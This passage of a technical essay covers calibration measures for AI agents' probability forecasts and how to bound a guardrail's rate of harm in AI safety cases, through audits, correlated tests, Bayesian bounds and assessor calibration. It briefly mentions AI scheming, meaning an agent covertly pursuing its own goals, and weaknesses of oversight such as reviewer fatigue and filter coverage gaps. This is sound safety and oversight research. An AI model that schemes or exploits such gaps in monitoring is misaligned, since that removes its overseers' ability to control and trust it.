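Hu and Wu call this the calibration fixed decision loss. For a choice among any number of actions, it is the amount an agent could gain by using the best possible rule for turning its stated probabilities into actions. An evaluator who doesn't know what decisions the forecasts will support can use the calibration decision loss (CDL), which is the largest such loss over all decisions whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. If the CDL is 0.03, anyone who trusts the forecasts loses at most 0.03 on average, or 0.3 if the utilities span a range of 10.

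Gopalan and Hu give the relation between CDL and ECE as

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{CDL} \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{ECE}$$

The upper limit is the bound on swap regret from the proof that calibrated predictions leave no swap regret. The lower limit shows how much less harm the same error can do when the forecasts are spread out. Suppose an agent overstates every probability by ten points, so its ECE is 0.10. A user acts whenever the forecast is above 50%, and scores 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. If all the forecasts are just above 50%, the user loses 0.20 on average. If they are spread evenly over the whole range, the threshold falls between the stated and real probabilities in only about one case in ten, and the average loss is about 0.01.

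CDL is also easier to keep low than ECE. For a forecaster that learns each outcome before making the next forecast, Hu and Wu found a method whose CDL shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/2}$ over $T$ steps, a rate that no method can reach for ECE.

CDL is therefore close to ideal as a measure of harm. But it can be zero only if ECE is zero, so, like ECE, it is hard to estimate from samples. Gopalan and colleagues conclude in their 2025 paper on calibration for decision making that no finite number of cases is enough to estimate CDL for an arbitrary forecaster.

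### Smooth calibration and distance to calibration

Smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced, is much easier to estimate. Imagine an auditor who bets against the forecasts. For each stated probability $v$, the auditor chooses a stake $w(v)$ between −1 and 1, which is positive if the event should happen more often than stated and negative if it should happen less often. The auditor's average winnings are

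$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,w(\hat p)\,(Y-\hat p)\,\bigr]$$

An auditor who can choose the stakes freely does best by betting 1 on every underestimate and −1 on every overestimate, and the winnings then equal the ECE. Smooth calibration error is the most the auditor can win if the stakes on any two forecasts can differ by no more than the forecasts themselves. In the example with forecasts of 49% and 51%, the stakes can differ by only 0.02, so the auditor wins about 0.005 instead of 0.49. Moving every forecast by one percentage point changes the smooth calibration error by at most 0.02.

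A related measure, distance to calibration, is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them calibrated. In the example, moving 49% and 51% to 50% is enough, so the distance is 0.01. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) proved that smooth calibration error is within a factor of two of the smallest distance consistent with the forecasts and results, and gave efficient ways to compute both from a sample.

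The true distance may be much larger than this minimum. Suppose an agent states a 49% or 51% chance of success at random, and half its tasks succeed whichever it states. If nothing about the tasks distinguishes successes from failures, the nearest calibrated forecaster states 50% every time, at a distance of 0.01. If something does distinguish them, a calibrated forecaster could move 1% of the forecasts from one value to the other, at a distance of 0.0002. The record of forecasts and results is the same in both cases. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, explain that such a record can therefore reveal the true distance only to within a quadratic factor, meaning that a distance of $\varepsilon$ may look like one of $\varepsilon^2$.

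The more serious weakness is that smooth calibration error can be tiny even when the forecasts mislead a user who acts at a sharp threshold. The agent that states 49% for failures and 51% for successes has a smooth calibration error of about 0.005, and so does an agent that does the reverse. But a user who acts on forecasts above 50% is always right with the first agent and always wrong with the second.

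Adding noise to the forecasts restores some protection. With random noise of up to ten points in either direction, the user is right 55% of the time with the original agent and 45% of the time with the reversed one. Reinterpreting the reversed agent's noisy forecasts would now gain only ten percentage points. In general, Gopalan and colleagues prove that with noise of up to $\sigma$, a user who trusts the noisy forecasts loses at most a constant multiple of

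$$\sigma + \frac{\text{smooth calibration error}}{\sigma}$$

compared with the best other use of the same noisy forecasts. This sum is smallest when $\sigma$ is the square root of the smooth calibration error. An error of 0.0001 then gives a bound of about 0.02, times the constant. The noise also makes the original agent's forecasts nearly useless, so a developer who can recalibrate the agent should do that instead. Hartline, Wu and Yang, in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025), likewise found that adding noise to forecasts that are close to calibrated gives weaker guarantees than methods that aim directly at a low ECE or CDL.

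Users can't avoid the square root by using the forecasts more cleverly, as an example adapted from Bairaktari and colleagues shows. One agent states 40% or 60% at random for tasks that succeed half the time. Another always states 40%, and 39% of its tasks succeed. Both have a smooth calibration error of 0.01. If acting is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 47%, a user who sees a forecast of 40% should act if it came from the first agent but not if it came from the second. A user who knows only the forecast and the smooth calibration error can't tell which agent it came from.

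### U-calibration and utility-aware calibration

U-calibration, which Kleinberg and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares the user's results with a weaker benchmark, the best single action taken every time. The user's regret is how much better that action would have done, and the U-calibration error is the largest regret over all decisions with utilities between 0 and 1. A low error guarantees that trusting the forecasts is nearly as good as the best fixed policy, such as "always attempt" or "never attempt". Hegazy and colleagues note that the theory is about sequential forecasts of yes-or-no events. An evaluator can estimate the error from a finite sample, since the comparison involves only thresholds and fixed actions.

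The guarantee is modest, because an agent with no swap regret can still lose utility through miscalibration. Suppose that the agent with 1 to gain and 9 to lose states a correct 99% on half its tasks and 95% on the other half, of which only 85% succeed. It attempts every task and averages 0.2 per task. Replacing every attempt with a refusal would bring 0, so the agent has neither regret about fixed actions at these stakes nor swap regret. But attempting only the tasks rated at 99% would average 0.45 over all tasks. The fixed decision loss is therefore 0.25, because it compares the agent with the best rule that can choose a different action for each stated probability.

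Utility-aware calibration, from Hegazy and colleagues, tests whether the agent correctly predicts the utility it will get. Let $u$ be the utility that results from using a forecast, and $\hat u$ the utility that the forecast implies. The error is

$$\sup_{I}\;\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(u-\hat u)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat u \in I]\bigr]\,\bigr|$$

where $I$ can be any interval of predicted utilities. If the error is small, then among all the cases in which the agent predicted, say, a utility between 0.4 and 0.6, the total disappointment is small. This is close to what a safety argument based on expected utility needs, particularly when there are more than two outcomes.

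Suppose success has a utility of 1, a harmless failure −1 and a harmful failure −99. An agent assigns these outcomes probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, so it expects a utility of about +0.70. If the real frequencies are 90%, 9% and 1%, its forecasts of success are perfectly calibrated, but its average utility is −0.18. Comparing its predicted utility with the utility it actually receives would reveal this problem, which a test of its success forecasts would miss.

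For one stated utility function, the evaluator compares only two numbers per case, so they can estimate the measure from a finite sample however many outcomes there are. For a rich family of utility functions, Hegazy and colleagues show that the evaluator can't measure the worst case in advance, but can often check whichever function a user brings. The measure tests whether the agent's expectations are accurate, not whether its choices are good, so an agent that correctly predicts mediocre results will pass. The guarantee about choices covers only users who act when the predicted utility is above a threshold. These users could gain at most twice the error by rescaling the predictions without changing their order.

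### Measures to test and measures to act on

Rossellini and colleagues call a measure testable if an evaluator can reliably estimate it from a finite sample, and actionable if a low value limits the losses of people who use the forecasts. ECE and CDL are actionable but not testable. Smooth calibration error is testable but not actionable without added noise.

This conflict is unavoidable if users act on the exact forecasts. The proof by Bairaktari and colleagues, published in May 2026, reuses the calibrated forecaster that never repeats a value. A user who faces only a sample of its cases could, in hindsight, have replaced each forecast with the result that followed it. If the task is to announce a probability and the penalty is the squared error, this would have reduced the penalty by about 0.24 per case. An actionable measure must be at least this high on the sample, however large the sample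 is. A testable measure must approach zero as the sample grows, because the forecaster is calibrated, so no measure can be both actionable and testable.

Researchers have avoided the conflict by weakening one of the requirements. The table compares how quickly the estimation error of several measures shrinks as the number of cases $n$ grows. Bairaktari and colleagues collected or proved these rates, and "soft-binned CDL" is their own measure.

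| Measure | Whose losses it limits | Estimation error | Cases needed to cut the error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | Everyone who trusts the exact forecasts | Does not shrink | No number is enough |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | Everyone who adds noise | $n^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times as many |
| Binned ECE | Everyone who rounds to the bins | $n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times as many |
| Cutoff calibration error | Users compared with order-preserving corrections | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times as many |
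| Soft-binned CDL | Everyone who rounds as prescribed | $n^{-1/2}\log n$ | Somewhat more than 100 times as many |

Cutoff calibration error is Rossellini and colleagues' proposal. It is the largest net error over any range of stated probabilities:

$$\sup_{I}\;\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\hat p)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat p \in I]\bigr]\,\bigr|$$

If cutoff calibration error is low, no correction that preserves the forecasts' order would help a user much. Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction to such corrections by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Bairaktari and colleagues object that a forecaster may be wrong in ways that these corrections don't fix. When they replaced each forecast $p$ with $1-p$ in simulations, cutoff calibration error stopped tracking users' losses.

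For an agent that only decides whether to attempt a task, the measure is more useful than this objection suggests. If the agent had left alone every task it attempted, it would have gained

$$(G+L)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(t-Y)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat p>t]\bigr] \;\le\; (G+L)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat p-Y)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat p>t]\bigr]$$

because $\hat p$ is above $t$ in all these cases. The right-hand side is at most $G+L$ times the cutoff calibration error. The same argument covers the tasks the agent declined, so the measure limits swap regret for any choice between two actions. With more actions, the guarantee becomes weaker.

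Rossellini and colleagues also show that, with 95% confidence, the estimate from $n$ independent cases is within about $22.4/\sqrt{n}$ of the true value, so a margin of 0.05 takes about 200,000 cases. This worst-case formula is very cautious. In Bairaktari and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 cases, the standard deviation of the estimate was only 0.012 to 0.016.

Gopalan and colleagues (2025) work out which restrictions on CDL make it testable. They assume yes-or-no outcomes, bounded losses and independent cases from one distribution, and compare trusting the forecasts with applying corrections from a chosen family. The number of cases needed depends on how many ways the family can sort forecasts into those above and below a threshold, which they measure by the family's VC dimension $d$. An evaluator needs at most about $d/\varepsilon^2$ cases, ignoring constants and logarithms, to distinguish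 a loss above some limit from one that is lower by $\varepsilon$. Any test needs at least about $\sqrt{d}$ cases, even if it only has to accept perfectly calibrated forecasters and reject those with a loss above 1/8.

For corrections that keep the forecasts in order, $d$ is 1, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes on the order of 400 cases. If a correction can raise forecasts above a threshold in up to five separate ranges, $d$ is 10 and the number is about 4,000. Smooth calibration error is easy to estimate, but CDL limited to smooth corrections is impossible to estimate, because a very smooth correction can still reverse a decision by moving a forecast from 50.1% to 49.9%.

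The same analysis supports a common repair, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It sorts past cases by stated probability, starts with the observed frequency at each value, and merges neighbouring groups until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the corrected forecasts serve every user about as well as the best order-preserving correction for that user. Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve, has no such guarantee. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which it leaves forecasts miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

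Bairaktari and colleagues weaken a different requirement. Instead of limiting the corrections, they ask users to round the forecasts before acting on them, which puts many cases at each value. For a grid of multiples of $1/m$, their method rounds each forecast at random to one of the two nearest grid points, so that its average stays the same. Let $\pi_j$ be the share of forecasts rounded to $j/m$, and $q_j$ the frequency of the event among them. They then compute

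$$\mathrm{SCDL}_m = \max_{i}\Bigl[\,\sum_{j\le i}\pi_j\Bigl(q_j-\tfrac{i+1}{m}\Bigr)_+ + \sum_{j>i}\pi_j\Bigl(\tfrac{i}{m}-q_j\Bigr)_+\Bigr]$$

Like the formula for an agent's loss, this counts only the cases where the forecast and the real frequency are on opposite sides of a threshold. It ignores errors that rounding alone could cause. A finer grid reduces the error from rounding but can reveal more miscalibration, so the final measure uses whichever $m$ among 2, 4, 8 and so on minimises the larger of $\mathrm{SCDL}_m$ and $1/m$.

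With $n$ independent cases and yes-or-no outcomes, the estimation error shrinks almost as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, and there is a proof that no measure with a comparable guarantee can beat that rate. In the simulations with 1,000 cases, soft-binned CDL usually varied less between samples than binned ECE, cutoff calibration error or smooth calibration error.

The guarantee is loose. With a soft-binned CDL of 0.05, the user rounds to multiples of 1/32 and loses at most about 0.16 when utilities run from 0 to 1. For the agent with 1 to gain and 9 to lose, that bound becomes 1.6 per task, several times the losses in the earlier table. The developer would also have to build the rounding into the agent's choices, because the bound doesn't cover an agent that acts on its exact probabilities.

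*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, as both testable and actionable. No testable measure can fully protect users who act on exact forecasts, so rankECE's guarantee must also be limited in some way.

### What an evaluator should report

Much of this difficulty comes from wanting one number that protects every possible user. Someone evaluating a particular agent often knows the stakes and can measure the error that matters at those stakes. The table gives invented results for the agent with a 90% threshold on 400 tasks, which it attempted because it rated them at 95%.

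| Kind of task | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval | Average utility expected | Average utility received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 368 | 92% | 89–94% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Code edits | 300 | 288 | 96% | 93–98% | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Database migrations | 100 | 80 | 80% | 71–87% | +0.5 | −1.0 |

The overall gap is only three points and its interval includes the threshold, so the overall results don't show whether the attempts are worthwhile on average. The separate rows for each kind of task show that the agent should keep editing code and stop migrating databases. The evaluator should choose the kinds of task before seeing the results, since a search through enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance.

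The most important figure is the one-sided error just above the threshold, which is how far the real success rate falls below the stated one among tasks that the agent only just decided to attempt. Evaluators should report underconfidence separately, because it makes the agent miss opportunities rather than cause harm, and a combined figure would hide which error the agent makes. If users will apply different thresholds, evaluators can report the loss at each one, or the cutoff calibration error. Anyone who still reports ECE should fix the bins in advance and show how the result changes with other bins.

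Every estimate needs an interval. The intervals in the table assume that the tasks are independent, and would be wider if one faulty server had caused many of the migrations to fail. For rare harms, intervals can be too wide to support any conclusion.

An agent can avoid all overconfidence above the threshold by attempting nothing, so the evaluator should also report the share of tasks attempted and a measure of discrimination, such as the AUROC. In testing, the evaluator should have the agent try the tasks it would decline, where that is safe. Otherwise the evaluator won't know how many of those tasks the agent could have done, and the AUROC will cover only the tasks the agent already thought it could do.

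## How to bound miscalibration in a safety case

A safety case that relies on a guardrail needs a separate claim that approved actions cause harm no more often than the guardrail's ratings imply. Developers can test this claim by auditing approved actions, but detecting rare harms takes a very large number of audits. When testing can't establish the claim, the case has to rest on other safeguards and on expert judgement, and the experts' probabilities may be miscalibrated too.

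### The calibration claim

Suppose a guardrail approves an action only if it puts the chance of harm at 1 in 10,000 or less. Over a million approvals, its ratings promise at most 100 harmful actions on average. To show that the real average is no higher, a developer has to support four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: every action goes through the guardrail | Permission settings, logs | Some actions take another route |
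| Blocking: the guardrail stops every action it rates above 1 in 10,000 | Software tests, logs | A software fault lets some of these actions run |
| Calibration: approved actions cause harm no more often than their ratings imply | Independent audits of randomly chosen approvals | Too few audits, or harm that auditors miss |
| Transfer: conditions in use match those in the audit | Records of tasks, tools and model versions | An update or a new kind of task |

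A defeater is a doubt that, if correct, would undermine the safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain that a defeater may contradict a claim, cast doubt on the evidence for it, or break the link between the two. A high rate of harm among approved actions would contradict the calibration claim. Careless auditing would cast doubt on the evidence, and a change in the agent's tasks since the audit would break the link.

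A short equation shows why the blocking claim isn't enough. With $\hat p$ as the stated probability of harm and $Y=1$ for an action that causes harm,

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid \text{approved}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\hat p \mid \text{approved}]}_{\le\,1/10{,}000} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y-\hat p \mid \text{approved}]}_{\text{calibration gap}}$$

Blocking actions rated above a threshold limits the average probability of harm that the guardrail assigns to approved actions, but not how often those actions cause harm. If that average is 1 in 10,000 and the calibration gap is 9 in 10,000, a million approvals could cause 1,000 harms even though the guardrail enforces its threshold perfectly. For this argument, the developer needs to bound only how far the guardrail understates harm among the actions it approves, not its error at every stated probability.

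Even a well-calibrated classifier gives no protection in chats it doesn't check, and such gaps in coverage occur in practice. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026.

The case also has to define harm, or auditors won't know what to count. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that Google DeepMind argued in its safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause "severe harm" but never defined the term. The reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above \$1 billion from a single incident.

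### What three thousand clean audits show

Suppose independent auditors check 3,000 randomly chosen approvals and find no harm. If the real rate of harm is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean audit would have only a 5% chance. For $n$ audits,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

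because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

The bound here is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Over a million approvals, the ratings imply at most 100 harms, but the audit is compatible with about 1,000. The audit therefore can't confirm that the guardrail is calibrated, though it may well be. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the auditors need about 30,000 clean audits, which would take 10,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

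A guardrail that only just meets the target, with a real harm rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 5% chance of passing this test by getting through 30,000 audits without a harm. To have a 90% chance of passing, its real rate must be about 1 in 285,000. One harm among the audited cases raises the number of audits needed from 30,000 to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000.

Developers need fewer audits if they know where harm could occur. Suppose 90% of approved actions run in a sealed test environment, and the developer can show by other means that these actions can't cause harm. The auditors can then concentrate on the remaining 10%. With 3,000 clean audits there, the bound for those actions is 1 in 1,000, so the bound for all approvals is 1 in 10,000. The safety case then depends on the test environment staying sealed as well as on the guardrail.

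Searching for failures is a poor substitute for random audits. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that current methods look for inputs on which a model behaves catastrophically, and that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. Finding a dangerous approval proves that the guardrail can fail, but an unsuccessful search gives no upper bound on how often it fails, because the searchers didn't draw their cases at random from real use.

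### What breaks the calculation

The 3/n rule assumes that the audits are independent. Suppose the 3,000 approvals come from 60 software projects, with 50 from each. If the approvals within each project are either all harmful or all harmless, the auditors have in effect checked only 60 cases, and the bound is 5% rather than 0.1%. When the correlation is weaker, a common approximation divides the number of audits by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of audits per project and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. A correlation of 0.1 gives about 510 effective audits and a bound of about 0.6%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

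Auditors also miss some harms. If they notice a share $s$ of them, the bound rises to $3/(sn)$, so auditors who catch half need 60,000 clean audits to reach a bound of 1 in 10,000. A developer can estimate $s$ by planting actions known to be harmful. If the auditors catch 45 of 50, the 95% lower bound on $s$ is about 80%, and the bound from 3,000 audits rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the developer can be only 90% confident in the result. Real harms may also be harder to spot than planted ones, especially if they appear months later.

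Shift weakens the bound further. If some kinds of action become up to ten times as common in use as in the audit, the bound rises tenfold, to 1 in 100. An update to the agent or the guardrail may make the old audits irrelevant. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that engineers in established safety-critical industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. If a developer updates an AI agent every few weeks, this could mean auditing it almost continuously.

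### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software requires. Under the 3/n rule, showing that a failure rate is at most one in a billion per hour takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion for systems that run several separately written versions of a program. These systems gain reliability only if the versions tend not to fail together, which is also very hard to establish by testing.

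Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) found that the dependability required of software in the most critical roles is often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the levels "that can be claimed with scientific justification are relatively modest". A long record without accidents therefore supports a much weaker claim than people tend to assume, although these findings don't show that the software is unsafe.

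AI safety cases can run into the same limit even when the target doesn't look extreme. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a trial safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. If the agent took 100,000 actions in that time, the average chance of harm per action would have to be at most about one in a billion. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 per action would be far too lenient, even if it were perfectly calibrated.

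The RobotCorp case divides its target among the possible causes of harm. It allows 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues its own goals. It supports the limit for scheming with checks on the code, physical controls on the robots, and evidence that the agent lacks the ability to scheme.

Combining safeguards makes a low probability of failure much easier to reach, but only if the safeguards fail independently. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 200 cases fail together once in 40,000. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that also defeats the other, both fail about once in 2,000. Barrett and colleagues list the possibility of a shared failure as an open and serious defeater. They present their safety case as unfinished, and as one that could justify funding further safety measures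 but not yet deployment.

A developer could try a similar multiplication for the guardrail. If 3,000 random proposals from the agent contain no harmful ones, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 1 in 1,000 proposals is harmful. If the guardrail also blocks all of 59 harmful test actions, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses at most 5% of such actions. Multiplying the two bounds shows, with at least 90% confidence, that at most 1 in 20,000 proposals is harmful and gets past the guardrail. This takes only about 3,000 audits. The weak point is that the test actions must resemble the harmful actions the agent will eventually propose, which the developer has not yet seen.

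### When testing cannot reach the target

The simplest response is a stricter threshold, but the developer then needs new audits to show that the harm rate has fallen. If the ratings are calibrated, lowering the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 reduces the maximum expected harms per million approvals from 100 to 10. But if only half of the audited actions would pass the new threshold, 1,500 audits still apply, and the upper bound they give on the harm rate rises to 1 in 500. The real rate has probably still fallen, provided the guardrail gives harmful actions higher ratings than harmless ones.

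A safety margin divides the threshold by $k$, the largest factor by which the guardrail understates the risk. Developers can estimate $k$ where harm is common enough to count. Suppose they run 2,000 actions, each rated at a 1% risk of harm, in a sealed environment and observe 60 harms instead of the expected 20. This suggests a $k$ of about 3. They would have to assume that the same factor applies to actions rated at 1 in 10,000, because those harms are too rare to count.

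The guardrail could also abstain on unfamiliar actions and block them. This keeps the agent closer to the conditions of the audit but prevents some useful work. It fails when the guardrail misclassifies an unfamiliar action as familiar.

Human reviewers can check the approvals rated most likely to cause harm. Suppose the top 5% contain 60% of the harms and reviewers catch 80% of those. They would prevent 48% of all harms with 50,000 reviews per million approvals. If the ratings were unrelated to actual harm, the same number of reviews would prevent only 4%. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists automation bias (trusting the machine too much), alert fatigue and time pressure among the weaknesses of human oversight, and notes that AI systems may produce more than people can realistically review.

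A developer can limit the expected number of harms without improving the agent's probabilities by capping the number of approvals. If the probability of harm per approval is at most 1 in 1,000, stopping after 100,000 approvals keeps the expected number of harms to at most 100. The developer can raise the cap as clean audits accumulate. Backups and narrow permissions also help by limiting the damage from each harm.

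Monitoring can also limit the total harm if the developer decides in advance what will trigger withdrawal. Suppose the agent gets 10,000 approvals a day and monitoring detects half of the harms. If the guardrail meets its target of 1 harm in 10,000 approvals, there is an average of one harm a day, so withdrawing the agent after any detected harm would soon shut down a system that works as promised. A better trigger is at least four detected harms in one day. This would happen about once in 570 days if the guardrail meets its target, but on 73% of days if the real rate is 1 in 1,000.

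At that higher rate, about 14 harms would occur before the trigger, and ten more each day until the agent went offline. In an illustrative argument about cyberattacks, Barrett, Fox and colleagues allow five days to update the safety case after detecting a new kind of attack and one more to take the AI system offline. Those six days would add 60 harms here, for a total of about 74 instead of 1,000 over a million approvals. They also note that their argument could fail if a company under pressure did not follow its emergency plan. A trigger that requires several harms also would not protect against a single catastrophe.

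### Conservative Bayesian inference

Besides audit results, an assessor may know how a guardrail's developers built it and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the audits, but it normally requires a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible rate of harm. Few assessors could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief.

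Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence that the rate of harm is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $b$ be a higher rate that the safety case must rule out. The least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$, and the rest on a rate just above $b$, because this is the unacceptable rate that clean audits find hardest to rule out. After $n$ clean audits, the assessor can be at least this confident that the rate is no higher than $b$:

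$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

The table shows the results for $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 100,000 and $b$ = 1 in 10,000. Its last column uses a different least favourable prior, the one that maximises the expected number of harms.

| Confidence before the audits | Confidence after 3,000 clean audits | Clean audits needed for 95% confidence | Highest expected harms per million approvals, after 3,000 clean audits |
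|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 32,700 | 103 |
| 90% | 92% | 8,300 | 23 |
| 95% | 96% | 0 | 16 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the target is met needs 8,300 clean audits instead of 30,000. The one who starts at 95% needs none, which shows how much the method relies on the assessor's opinion. The audits barely raise anyone's confidence that the target is met, but they are very good at ruling out high rates. Before any audits, an assessor with 90% confidence must allow for a useless guardrail, so the worst-case chance of harm is about 10% per approval. After 3,000 clean audits, it falls to about 1 in 43,000.

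In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) started from the idea that some uncertainty about safety claims is inevitable, so expert judgement will always play a part. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) worked out the lowest probability of future failure-free operation consistent with an assessor's beliefs.

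The method can also allow for correlated tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives examples from nuclear plants and self-driving vehicles. In these examples, if an assessor has too little confidence before testing begins, even favourable results eventually lower their confidence that the system is reliable enough. In some cases, a perfect record inspires less confidence than one with a few failures, possibly because it can be a sign of strong correlation, which would make each test less informative.

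Salako and Zhao also found that each failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed. In the guardrail example, a harm is ten times as likely at a rate of 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in 100,000, so after one harm, an assessor comparing those two rates would need about 25,600 more clean audits to regain their earlier confidence.

### The calibration of the assessors

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's general method for safety cases, assessors look for defeaters and resolve them before putting numbers on their confidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied it to part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim depends on three judgements based on evidence and four supporting assumptions, all seven of which must hold.

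Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine the assessors' confidence in the components, $p_1$ to $p_7$. If the components are independent, the overall confidence is the product $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_7$. The more cautious method adds up the doubts, and needs no assumption of independence:

$$P(\text{claim}) \ge 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{7}(1-p_i)$$

With invented confidence values between 60% and 90% for the seven components, the product was 17% and the cautious bound was zero. To reach 95% overall by either method, the assessors would need to be about 99.3% confident in every component. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very difficult, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components.

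The assessors must also be calibrated. If they state 99.3% for each component but are right only 95% of the time, the chance that all seven hold is about 70%, assuming independence. An assessor would need about 430 correct judgements in a row to show that the 99.3% is justified, by the 3/n rule. Safety assessors rarely make that many comparable judgements, and many of their claims never turn out clearly true or false.

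One argument for using numbers is that they help a developer see where more work would help. In the cyberattack example, resolving a doubt about detecting attacks would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving a doubt about the emergency plan would raise it only to 20%. Numbers also let a developer compare arguments for the same claim and decide when to stop collecting evidence.

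But these calculations can give misleading totals. Splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the total, even when it makes the reasoning more careful. Barrett and colleagues cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that some quantitative methods give implausible results and that their supporters seldom test them. They also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed such methods negatively and one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby advise using the totals for comparisons and giving little weight to their absolute values.

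Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates more reproducible with a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, assigned expert roles such as economist and policy analyst. In up to five rounds, each copy gave a probability and received the others' answers. On 100 questions about world events, the panel was better calibrated than the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The panel then gave seven of eight defeaters in the cyber case a 62–73% chance of being right.

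Across ten runs of the panel, the standard deviation of its estimates for each defeater was only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows the method is repeatable, but 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Good calibration on world events also doesn't show that the panel can judge a technical objection to a safety case.

In their review of Google DeepMind's safety case, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues used verbal grades to describe how strongly the evidence supported its claims. They decided against numerical estimates because these would have been too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The tests gave "moderate" support to the claim that the model did badly on the stealth tasks, but only "weak" support to the claim that it lacked the stealth to cause severe harm in use. The reviewers did not assess confidence in the case as a whole, because too many defeaters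 remained.

Numbers are easier to justify for the guardrail's rate of harm than for an assessor's overall confidence, because anyone can check the arithmetic behind 3,000 clean audits and dispute its assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly suggest that a safety case meant to establish a probability should include that probability in its argument.

### What developers and standards say

Anthropic rates risk in words in its risk reports. In February 2026, it called the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic later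 said it made the change because it was more uncertain after recent incidents.

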